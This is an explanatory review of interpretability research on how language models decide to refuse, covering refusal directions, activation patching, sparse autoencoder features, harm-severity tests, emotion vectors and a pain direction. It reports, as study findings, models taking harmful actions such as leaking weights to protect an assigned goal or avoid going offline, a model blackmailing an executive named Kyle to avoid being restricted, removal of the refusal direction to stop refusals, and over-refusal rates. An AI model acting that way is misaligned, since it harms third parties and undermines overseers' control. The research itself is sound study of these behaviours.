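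A refusal direction that forms late could still depend on moral content that formed early. Reblitz-Richardson defined a moral judgment direction as the difference between activations that precede approving verdicts and those that precede disapproving ones, measured at the chat-template token where the model's reply begins. Its cosine with the refusal direction at the same token was 0.10. Little can be concluded from this value alone, because activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. Random directions there often have cosines well above 0.10, which makes meaningful overlap hard to distinguish from chance. A low cosine is also compatible with a strong influence, as the harm direction in Sarvam-30B showed.

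### Copying only the moral part of an activation

Patching gets around the problem because it measures influence rather than angle. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral standing. One illustrative pair asks for help embezzling an employer's funds or for help managing them honestly. The experiment copied activations from the run on one request into the run on its partner, and measured how far this moved the model along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction. It then repeated the copying with only the part of the activations that lay along the main moral directions, and calculated

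R(k) = (movement when copying only the first k moral directions) / (movement when copying everything)

If copying everything moved the refusal score by 10, and copying three moral directions moved it by 3, then R(3) would be 0.3. The moral directions for this test came from differences between matched moral and neutral sentences, and were ranked by how much of the variation each accounts for.

| Moral directions copied (k) | R(k) for judgment | R(k) for refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
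|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Copying 16 directions reproduced about two thirds of the movement in judgment and about a quarter of the movement in refusal. The share reproduced for judgment kept rising as more directions were added, while the share for refusal stopped rising after the third. Copying a single harm direction, built from request pairs of the same kind, reproduced 0.33 of the movement in refusal, and copying random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and mostly not on the wider moral content that affects judgment.

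The first half of that conclusion is too strong. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the movement, roughly two thirds comes from something else, and about 76% comes from outside all 16 moral directions. The study does not identify this remainder, which could be the topic, particular words, further harm information that a single direction misses, or information about who gets hurt. The ten attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction do not help identify it, since none clearly specialises in harm or moral content.

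The harm direction may itself contain a victim. In the embezzlement pair the employer appears in both requests but loses money in only one. In terms of the toy table, subtracting "harmless, with a person" from "harmful, with a person" gives

(4,3,2) − (1,3,0) = (3,0,2)

Comparing a harmful request with a harmless one that mentions the same employer controls for the mention of a person, but it doesn't separate the representation of a victim from that of harm in general. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model refuses because the employer would lose something or because the request resembles other harmful ones. Distinguishing these would require a third request that is equally harmful and mentions the employer, but in which the employer loses nothing.

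The difference between judgment and refusal is also less certain than it appears in the table. The first run used 23 pairs. For a replication, Reblitz-Richardson wrote 48 more and kept the 19 in which the model's responses to the two members differed enough to be useful. The new pairs alone gave a similar plateau for refusal, at 0.16 to 0.22, but with an interval that touched zero. The new pairs did not provide a new test of judgment, whose figures come from pairs used in both runs. The only direct comparison of the two shares, for the three-dimensional moral subspace, gave a difference of 0.21 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

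Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. OLMo-3 normally refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from the activations at one layer, the model refused 74, and every request that changed went from an answer to a refusal. Removing any of five random directions changed none. So something along the judgment direction does affect refusal in this model. However, removing the refusal direction in the same way, which would be expected to lower refusals, raised them to 78, with 33 requests changing to refusals and 17 to answers. It is therefore hard to tell from this intervention what the judgment direction, or any other, represents.

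### A severity ladder without victims

If refusal in OLMo-3 responded to a rich understanding of wrongdoing, it should become more common as requests become worse. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with requests graded over five levels while keeping the wording as similar as possible. The illustrative ladder is financial:

1. setting a monthly budget
2. moving money between one's own accounts to avoid a fee
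3. keeping cash deposits below the amount that banks must report
4. hiding business income from the tax authority
5. laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale

Refusal rates from the lowest level of the ladder to the highest were 0, 17%, 0, 17% and 17%. A rate of 17% would fit one refusal in six requests, which is too few requests to detect a slight trend. The model answered most of even the worst requests. The paper takes this as a sign that refusal depends on surface cues of harm rather than on intent. An equally simple explanation is that Ai2 trained OLMo-3 to refuse few requests of this type, since the model refused 25% to 62% of the requests in other sets.

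Severity in this ladder means how wrong or illegal the user's purpose is, not how badly anyone gets hurt. None of the five examples names a person who would suffer, and the cost of tax evasion is spread across a whole population. The flat refusal rates therefore provide almost no evidence about whether refusal takes account of injury to an affected person. Testing that requires a ladder that varies the injury itself.

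### Other models give other answers

The same patching test gave a different result in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused nine out of ten intentionally harmful requests. Llama's decision to refuse seems to form before layer 16, the layer used in the main OLMo-3 test, so Reblitz-Richardson compared the two models at layer 12. The table also includes Qwen2.5-7B, which was tested on 19 pairs. Qwen's judgment figure is calculated from the reported gap of 0.12 between the two shares.

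| Model | Refusal, via moral directions | Judgment, via moral directions | Refusal, via the harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, main test | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral directions account for most of the effect on refusal, as large a share as they account for in moral judgment. The harm direction accounts for less, and it overlaps little with the moral directions that produce the effect. A second kind of intervention also suggests that refusal and moral judgment are linked in Llama. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals without lowering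 accuracy on the moral questions.

OLMo-3 looks less extreme at layer 12, where the gap between judgment and refusal shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10. The choice of layer therefore strongly affects how narrow its refusal appears. The paper acknowledges that layer 12 was one of several defensible choices for Llama. Qwen falls in between, and the study classes its result as indeterminate.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, has no patching result. While the model is reasoning, its refusal direction aligns more closely with harm (cosine 0.49) than with the rest of the moral subspace (0.13), but this is only a correlation. A behavioural test provides stronger evidence. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before it replies, and when Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused all seven requests tried. Inserting the opposite reasoning turned about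 half of ten refusals into answers. So in a model of this type, a consideration in the written reasoning can influence refusal, whatever the harm signal was when the request came in. A remark there that Ben could die might affect the decision, though the experiment did not test reasoning about victims.

This evidence comes from one author, four fairly small models and a few dozen request pairs, so it does not establish how language models in general decide to refuse. The Llama result is the strongest evidence against a general rule that refusal uses only a narrow harm signal. But the wider content that Llama's refusals draw on is "moral" in the sense of fables and everyday good deeds, so the result is not evidence that those refusals use any information about a victim.

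### Features that feed refusal

Each direction so far is an average over many sentences, and an average can blend several concepts. Sparse autoencoders are a way of pulling them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation z as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

z ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b

Each v is the direction of one item, called a feature. Each f is that feature's strength for the current token, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths are zero. One autoencoder that Yu and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents activations of 4,096 numbers with about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active for a given token. Researchers label a feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and describing what those passages have in common, usually with the help of another language model. The label is a guess about when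 the feature is active and does not establish what the feature does.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace how harmful requests lead to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each affected the first word of a refusal, and kept the 20 with the largest effects overall. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and child abuse. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were common to all seven categories, and they called these refusal features. They treated features specific to some categories as harm features.

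Suppressing the harm features weakened the refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. Suppressing the harm features also made the models much less likely to begin their responses with "I", as in "I am sorry". When Yeo and colleagues held the refusal features at their original values, changing the harm features had little effect on Llama's behaviour, as one would expect if the harm features influence refusal through the refusal features. It had more effect on Gemma's behaviour, so the harm features may also influence refusal in other ways in that model.

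This fits the earlier steering results and adds some detail about the harm features. These often respond to specific words. For example, a feature for risky behaviour is active on "overdosing". Labels for the refusal features mention caution, restrictions and the need for expert approval. Some features outside the common set still appeared in several categories, with labels such as "violence", "legal terminology" and "consequences". Based on these, Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model might move from harm to legality, then to consequences, and then to refusal.

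They did not test this chain. A test would suppress the legality features and check whether the consequence features weaken while the harm features stay the same, then suppress the consequence features and check whether the refusal features weaken. If the chain exists, information about the affected person would most naturally enter at the consequences step. But next to legal terminology, "consequences" could as easily mean what would happen to the user, such as a prison sentence, as what would happen to Ben.

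None of the feature labels that Yeo and colleagues discuss refers to the person who would be hurt. Their method could have missed such a feature, because they considered only features close to the refusal direction. A feature for "Ben is in danger" might point in a different direction and still contribute to refusal several layers later. Suppressing all the selected features had the least effect on refusals of requests involving child abuse and adult content, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to how extreme those requests are. Refusal in those cases evidently depends on something outside the selected set, which might concern the child or might reflect especially thorough training on the topic.

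Yu and colleagues found the features that come closest to representing a victim. Among the features that best match their care direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some respond to descriptions of physical suffering and others to emotional distress. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one responds to bullying and coercion and another to empathy and compassion. These labels are more specific than harm in general because they describe what people undergo, but they do not distinguish the person who suffers from the person who causes the suffering. Yu's team steered with the ten best-matching features for each foundation together and recorded answers to the moral questionnaire, so it is unknown whether a feature for physical suffering contributes to any refusal.

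## Whether models grade harm by severity and consequence

A model that represented what would happen to Ben should treat a plan to bruise him differently from a plan to kill him. The requests given to OLMo-3 were graded by the user's wrongdoing, but other studies vary the harm itself. Nearly all of them measure models' answers rather than their internal computation, and they use "severity" to mean three different things.

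### Three senses of severity

A request can seem dangerous because it uses alarming words, because a bad outcome is likely, or because the loss would be large if that outcome happened. Only the size of the loss is severity as defined earlier. A request for a synonym of "murder" contains an alarming word but would harm no one. Probability and size of loss can also differ between two plans with the same expected harm. If one plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people and another has a 1 in 10 chance of killing one, both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths. A model that graded plans by expected harm would rate them equally, while a model that graded them only by the possible loss would rate the first as worse.

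Safety researchers often merge different aspects of harm, such as severity and likelihood. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a reasoning model grades replies on a four-level scale. A reply is "negligible" if its worst case is mild or the harm is extremely unlikely, and "high" if its worst case is severe, so an extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both descriptions. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), a moderation system, gives likelihood and extent separate weights. After the weights were fitted, however, unlikely effects counted for almost nothing and every extent above "minor" counted equally. In practice, the system did not rank a death above a lesser injury, although its design allowed it to.

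Severity ladders have a similar problem. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses four levels of harm and acknowledges that higher levels also involve different types of harm and add legal and reputational exposure. A model that becomes more cautious at higher levels might therefore be responding to legal risk rather than to the severity of the harm.

### Trading a goal against harm to people

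*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct goals that it could keep only by doing harm. The researchers paired each of 14 goals, from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, with each of 18 harms, making 252 conflicts. The harms fell into six categories, each with a low, an intermediate and a high tier. Two of the categories target a particular person at every tier. The paper's table also includes outcomes used only as reference points for severity.

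| Harm to people | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding help | Delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes | Causing a serious but not life-threatening injury by withholding urgent help | Leaving one person to die by cancelling an emergency dispatch |
| Coercion | Threatening to reveal a minor embarrassing mistake | Threatening to reveal a private affair | Threatening to release records likely to destroy a career |
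| Reference outcomes | A ten-minute wait for an online service | Loss of a month's income | A life-threatening injury |

One more reference outcome, the death of 100 people, sits above the high tier.

The study's "harm axis" is a scale built from the model's answers, and no activations went into it. Jaipersaud and Creager presented every pair of the 22 harms and reference outcomes and asked which would be worse to perform, using five phrasings and both orders. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each harm j a score v(j) such that

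P(j judged worse than k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v(j) − v(k)))

When two harms have equal scores, the model picks each as worse half the time, and when the scores differ by 2, it picks the higher-scoring harm about 88% of the time. One score per harm was enough to predict which harm the model judged worse in 98% of the comparisons, and in 96% of those withheld from the fit. The scores rose from short delays to lethal neglect and mass death.

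To see whether these scores predict choices, the researchers asked the model to pick between doing the harm and losing the goal. The difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer letters gives a margin in favour of harm, which they modelled as

margin ≈ α + β₁ × (importance of the goal) − β₂ × (severity of the harm)

The model leaned more towards refusal when the harm was worse, and more towards causing harm when the goal was more important. Severity and goal importance together explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for goal importance alone. The analysis fitted one slope across all 18 harms rather than a refusal rate for each severity tier, so it doesn't show how much more often the model refuses to let somebody die than to keep them waiting. Fitting a separate effect for each goal and harm raised the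 explained share to 81%, so much of the model's reluctance depends on the particular harm, regardless of its severity score.

The scale and the choices also share a weakness, because the same model produced both by picking letters after reading the same descriptions, and those descriptions differ in vocabulary as well as in loss. A model that reacted only to the words "emergency" and "die" would rank cancelling the dispatch as worse than the ten-minute delay and would also refuse it more readily. In addition, "worse to perform" covers both the wrongness of an act and the injury. *ManagerBench* (2025), which makes models choose between operational goals and avoiding harm, partly addresses this by using human ratings of severity. Models avoided harm more often in the scenarios that people rated as more severe, though many still did badly on those.

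Presentation strongly affected the model's choices even when severity was held constant. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in short fictional scenarios. The average probability of choosing harm was 38% when the model answered with a letter, while 48% of its free-text replies and 74% of its tool calls were harmful. In one conflict, the model could avoid ten minutes offline only by leaking proprietary model weights. The probability of the harmful letter was 0.84 with the bare prompt and below 0.001 with the scenario added, but the model leaked the weights in all ten free-text replies and all ten tool calls in that scenario.

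When the model had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 3% of runs. In 84% of runs it neither took that action nor refused, so refusal doesn't explain most of the low rate.

### Risky wording and risky outcomes

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models suffer from "consequence-blindness", meaning they react to how risky a request sounds and neglect what would happen if they fulfilled it. To separate the two, they use 600 test requests, each with a background sentence that sets how risky the request sounds and a neutrally worded question that sets how dangerous an answer would be. They label each part 0 or 1.

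When the labels for a request's wording and outcome agree, a model can respond correctly by following either one. Only requests that sound safe but have a dangerous outcome, or sound risky but have a harmless one, can show which it followed. A model that followed only the wording would get all of these wrong, and one that followed only the outcome would get them all right. The table gives error rates for seven of the 12 models tested.

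| Model | Safe-sounding, dangerous outcome: answered | Risky-sounding, harmless outcome: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct version | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 84% | 9% |

None of the 12 models followed the wording alone, since each had at least one of the two error rates below 27%. "Blindness" is therefore too strong a word for these results. Models with a low rate of one error tended to have a high rate of the other, which would be expected if they use both the wording and the consequences and differ mainly in how readily they refuse.

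The wording label also covers more than vocabulary, because the background sentence conveys the user's intentions. If a user announces a criminal purpose and then asks a harmless question, the model has reason to expect harm later. Refusing may be excessive, but it can reflect the probability of harm rather than a reaction to words.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues propose fine-tuning models on 4,000 answers that reason through the consequences of a request. They compared this with training on two other sets of answers to the same kinds of request, one with general reasoning about safety and one with no reasoning. The combined score in the last column weights each error by how harmful or unhelpful the reply was, and lower scores are better.

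| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dangerous outcome: answered | Harmless outcome: refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6% | 26.0% | 0.33 |
| Answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 0.35 |
| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 0.31 |
| Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 0.27 |

Consequence reasoning had the best combined score in both Qwen and Mistral-7B. But it doubled the rate at which Qwen refused harmless requests, and it beat general safety reasoning by only two to three percentage points on each type of error. Most of the change is that the models refuse more readily. On the harmless requests in XSTest, however, the trained Qwen answered more than before (71%, up from 66%), while Mistral answered slightly fewer (68%, down from 71%).

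Their probe is more relevant to what models represent. They trained it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations for requests whose two labels agreed, so it could have learned either label, and then tested it on requests whose labels conflicted. In the middle layers, its predictions matched the outcome label almost perfectly, but it did worse in early and late layers. The model therefore carries information about whether an outcome is dangerous, even for requests it handles wrongly. But the outcome label is only a yes or no, and it depends entirely on the question sentence. The probe may have learned which questions are dangerous without any information about who would suffer or how much. A classifier given only the text of the questions, like the ones Schwarz used, would help test this.

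A probe meant to detect attention to consequences can easily detect phrasing instead. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to distinguish moral questions that cite a social rule from questions about "the outcomes and effects on those involved". The probe correctly classified every new question built from the training templates. On 32 questions with fresh phrasing, it got 19 right, close to chance, while a simple keyword detector got 24. Steering along the probe's direction still changed the model's moral verdicts more than twice as much as steering along random directions. A direction can therefore affect moral judgments without being a reliable marker of attention to consequences.

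### A user in growing danger

*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the affected person is the user. In each of its 150 prompts, a user describes their situation and then asks for help with one of ten algebra problems. The situations cover five levels of danger, with three examples at each level.

| Level | Examples of the user's situation |
|---|---|
| 1. Distraction | Sitting in a loud airport terminal |
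| 2. Discomfort | Walking home in the dark |
| 3. Impairment | Dictating a message while driving on a highway |
| 4. Severe distress | Signs of a stroke; an overdose |
| 5. Extreme danger | Falling with a failed parachute; a cobra bite |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to do the mathematics more often as the danger grew, with refusals approaching 80% at the top two levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals also rose. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 nano almost never refused at any level, and over 90% of their answers were correct even at level 5. An instruction to put the user's safety above all else increased refusals at level 4 in Llama and Gemini but had little effect on Qwen.

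Lanzeray and colleagues attribute the split to training that rewards reasoning models for correct answers. The evidence for this is weak, as they partly acknowledge. They count GPT-4.1 nano as a reasoning model, although OpenAI offers it as a non-reasoning model, and the models also differ in many other ways.

The refusal rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also understate how often these models detected the danger. A reply counts as a refusal if it lacks a boxed final answer, so one that urges the user to call an ambulance and then solves the equation does not count. Both models often replied this way.

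The levels also mix the three senses of severity. Level 5 includes a blaring reactor alarm and a failed parachute. One level 4 user mentions only energy drinks, long hours and an aching jaw, which could signal heart trouble, but uses no alarming words. Comparing individual situations like these would help separate alarming vocabulary from actual danger, which averages by level cannot do.

### Looking for a graded signal inside the model

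No study found so far has trained a probe for graded severity on a chat model's activations and tested whether refusal depends on the representation the probe finds. The harm probes described earlier were trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or one kind of harm from another. These probes produce a continuous score, but it reflects how clearly a request belongs to the harmful group. An explicit request about stealing a bicycle could therefore score higher than an ambiguous request that would lead to someone's death.

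The closest match is *Calling the Bluff* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harmful online conversations by a different team from the moral-foundations work. The researchers graded conversations on five levels, from normal to critical, and trained linear probes to read the level from two small language encoders, which turn text into numbers but do not hold conversations. The probes were right 91% to 92% of the time. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the intensity and emotional charge of the text, which is closer to alarming vocabulary than to the size of a loss. Accuracy can also look high when a few levels are much more common than the rest. In separate runs with fully trained classifiers, a measure that counts all five levels equally reached only 0.36 to 0.46 out of 1.

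Two other studies predict graded quantities from the activations of chat models, but neither quantity is severity. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to reconstruct how people sort situations into ten moral categories. Care and harm was the easiest category to recover, but the best probe explained only 34% of the variation. A high value for this category means that a situation is strongly about harm, not that the harm is large.

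*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to measuring the size of a loss, because its probes predict how much a model prefers one outcome to another. In larger models, the probes are nearly as accurate as a scale fitted directly to the model's choices. In the same study, larger models' preferences over uncertain outcomes were closer to a probability-weighted average of their preferences over the possible results, which suggests that these models can combine likelihood with value. But the probes do not distinguish outcomes that rank low because they hurt people from outcomes the model disfavours for other reasons.

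### What a gradient in behaviour can establish

If refusals rise with severity, then something that varies with severity affects the output. This rules out the possibility that refusal depends only on a harm signal that is identical for every harmful request, but it does not establish that the model grades individual harms. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request contains a word from a fixed list, and such words occur in 10% of mild requests, 50% of serious ones and 90% of fatal ones. Its refusal rates would rise with severity in the same proportions, even though it only detects whether a listed word is present.

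Jaipersaud and Creager's results show how averages can mislead. When the model chose a letter and then acted on it, the rate of harmful action was close to 0 in 62 of the 252 conflicts and close to 1 in 135. Most conflicts had a nearly fixed outcome, although the underlying margins varied continuously. The margins are better evidence of grading than the rates, but they are still outputs, and many word-level cues added together could produce them.

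Behaviour that doesn't change with severity is just as ambiguous. Qwen3-32B may have failed to register that the user was dying, or it may have registered this and solved the equation anyway. Wu and colleagues' probe found information about outcomes that the model's responses did not consistently reflect, which makes the second possibility plausible.

A better test would change only the loss in an otherwise fixed sentence, for instance by changing a number. The drug-dose test of emotion vectors in the next section does this for danger to the user, and the later donation experiments vary the number of victims. For refusal, researchers could train a probe on the mildest and worst versions of one kind of harm, then check whether it correctly ranks intermediate versions of a different kind. Patching activations from a fatal version into a mild one would show whether refusal depends on the difference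 between them.

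## Internal signals for suffering in the model, the user and third parties

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two cheerful messages from a user who feels great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and wants help getting more. The messages differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 milligrams in one and a life-threatening 8,000 in the other. This study and several later ones address the question of who gets hurt more directly than the harm probes do, because they look for signals of suffering and try to identify whose suffering it is.

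### Emotion vectors and the drug dose

An emotion vector is a direction in the model's activations that represents the concept of one emotion. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. They then removed from each vector its components along the directions in which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text. The characters could be anyone, so this method doesn't tie a vector to a particular kind of person.

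In the Tylenol messages, the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference in early layers at the digit that changes. In later layers it was more active for the larger dose, with the sharpest difference at the last token before the reply. The user is not terrified, so the vector cannot be tracking the emotion the message expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation. The Tylenol messages are better evidence than the severity ladders because the danger to the user changes while the vocabulary stays almost the same.

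There are two reasons for caution. Activity at the last token before the reply also predicts the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87 in a separate set of prompts), so part of the signal there may reflect the model preparing a worried reply. The model may also represent 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller as dangerous no matter who takes it. To show that the signal concerns this user, the experiment would need comparison prompts in which someone else takes the tablets, or nobody does.

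The vectors also influence which activities the model says it prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465. On the usual Elo scale, the 791-point gap between the fraud and the tables means the model would choose the tables about 99% of the time.

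Activities tended to have lower preference scores when the "hostile" vector was more active on the words describing them (a correlation of −0.74), and higher scores when the "blissful" vector was more active (0.71). To test whether the vectors influenced preference, the researchers steered with them on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points on average, and "blissful" raised them by 212. If two activities had been equally preferred, the steered one would then win about 15% of the time with "hostile" and 77% with "blissful". Across 35 vectors, those that correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it the most.

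The fraud's low score might reflect the harm to its elderly victims, but it could equally reflect the illegality of fraud or the model's training to refuse such requests. The pretrained version of the model had broadly similar preferences, but the finished model ranked unsafe and misaligned activities consistently lower. Later training therefore specifically increased the aversion to harmful tasks, much as it produced most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3. Separating the effect of the victims from that of the crime would require comparing this fraud with one that is just as illegal but in which nobody loses their savings.

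### Whose emotion a vector tracks

An emotion vector represents whichever emotion is most relevant to the text at the current token, so the person whose emotion it represents can change from one token to the next. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone from the message itself, such as one from a user who dismisses weeks of chest pain. Emotion vector activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with activity just before the reply.

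In a blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant at a company and discovers that Kyle, the executive who is about to restrict it, is having an affair. The "desperate" vector's activity rose sharply when the model read Kyle's plea to keep the affair private. The vector was active again when the model reasoned its way towards blackmailing him, so its activity alone could not show whether the desperation was Kyle's or the model's.

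In one version of the scenario, run on an early snapshot of the model, steering with that vector raised the rate at which the model blackmailed Kyle from 22% to 72%, while steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Strengthening a signal for a negative emotion can therefore make the model more dangerous to a third party, presumably because the emotion then belongs to the character the model is playing.

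The researchers also looked for vectors specific to a speaker. They had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion, then built separate vectors for the emotions of the person speaking and the other person in the conversation. The two sets were nearly perpendicular. Neither was specific to the user or the assistant, since the same sets appeared when the speakers had generic names. The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other one. A third party such as Ben, whom a user wants to poison, is usually not one of the two speakers.

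A smaller experiment covers people who take no part in the conversation. In 16 short texts, one person has one emotion and a second person has another, and a later sentence mentions both again. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the vector for calm was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved the right one. A model would need this ability, called binding, to represent Ben as the victim. However, the texts state each emotion outright, and the experiment only reads the activations, so it does not show that later behaviour depends on the retrieved emotion.

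Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion inside the model and mostly failed to find one. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters express, hide or never mention what they feel. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers suggest that if the model has such a record, it may be stored in a form that attention can look up when needed. If information about victims works the same way, a probe that reads only the end of a request could miss it, because the information might appear only where the text mentions the victim.

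### A pain direction that rises for harm to the model

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for an internal signal for pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They define pain broadly, to include grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. Their core set has 100 sentences about painful situations and 100 controls, each of which shares one feature with the pain sentences: a threat that has not yet hurt anyone, anger or disgust, a bad state of the world, a harmless bodily sensation, or the form of a plain statement. The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls, after removing the main directions along which the controls vary. They built one version from sentences on a rigid template and another from freely written sentences. The second version separated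 pain from the controls with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in every model.

Injury explains only part of this, because sentences about painless injuries scored below sentences about pain but above the other controls. How distinct the pain direction is from other negative states depends on which sentences it is built against. Its average cosine similarity with the negative emotion direction was 0.21, but subtracting the controls guarantees a low value because it removes what pain shares with them. When Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity was 0.77.

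They then scored 420 short conversations. In 220, the user harms the model, for example with insults, gaslighting or threats to shut it down. In another 100, the user is suffering from something such as grief, abuse or a kidney stone. The remaining 100 are neutral. The table gives average scores in standard deviations from each model's mean over all 420 conversations.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
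|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| The user's suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

Harm to the model scored higher than the user's suffering on the pain direction in all 25 models. The user's physical pain scored −1.43, the lowest of any category and below small talk. The models do represent the user's distress, but along the fear and negative emotion directions, where the user's suffering scored higher than harm to the model. Fear still responded to both, though, at 1.12 above neutral for the user's suffering and 0.90 above neutral for harm to the model.

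The conversations differ in the kind of harm as well as in who is harmed. Harm to the model consists of hostility and pressure, while the user's suffering is mostly illness, loss and abuse by others. The hostile messages also address the model as "you". To check whether this affects the scores, Tagliabue and colleagues scored 60 kind messages addressed to the model. These averaged −0.03 on the pain direction, which is 0.32 above neutral. Harm to the model averaged 0.78 above neutral, so addressing the model may account for about two fifths of that rise.

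In a better control, the researchers rewrote 60 hostile messages so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The average pain score fell from +0.58 to +0.12 for insults and from +0.25 to −0.15 for rude criticism. About half of the rise above neutral disappeared, while fear fell much less. The pain direction thus depends partly on whom the words target, though users who berate themselves are both attacker and victim.

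It is still unclear whether that target is the model. In another test, the assistant spoke all the lines and the researchers read the activations where the user was about to reply. Harm to the user now scored +0.46, and the assistant's suffering scored −0.52. The direction had tracked whoever was about to speak. Telling the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot made little difference. But when the researchers presented each exchange as dialogue between two characters in a book the user was writing, the gap between harm and suffering shrank to about 22% of its usual size. The overall spread of scores also shrank in this version, but only to about half.

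Tagliabue and colleagues consider these follow-up tests exploratory. The results are consistent with a signal for harm to the next speaker. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found vectors for the person speaking but none specific to the assistant. Most victims of harmful requests neither speak nor receive the message, so they are more like the characters in the book, for whom the gap was smallest.

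### The dispute over whose pain it is

The pain direction might track only the topic of pain, regardless of who feels it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) attributes this argument to a public release built on Qwen3.5-4B. The release claims that pain directions built from first-person and third-person sentences are nearly identical, and that insults aimed at the model do not register. Ferrara tested both claims in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, using the sentences and method of Tagliabue and colleagues.

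The first-person and third-person directions overlap heavily but do not coincide, with cosine similarities of 0.73, 0.67 and 0.63 in the three models. First-person pain also scored about twice as far above its controls as third-person pain did. Pronouns explain little of this gap, since the score separated first-person from third-person pain with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for control sentences with the same change of pronoun.

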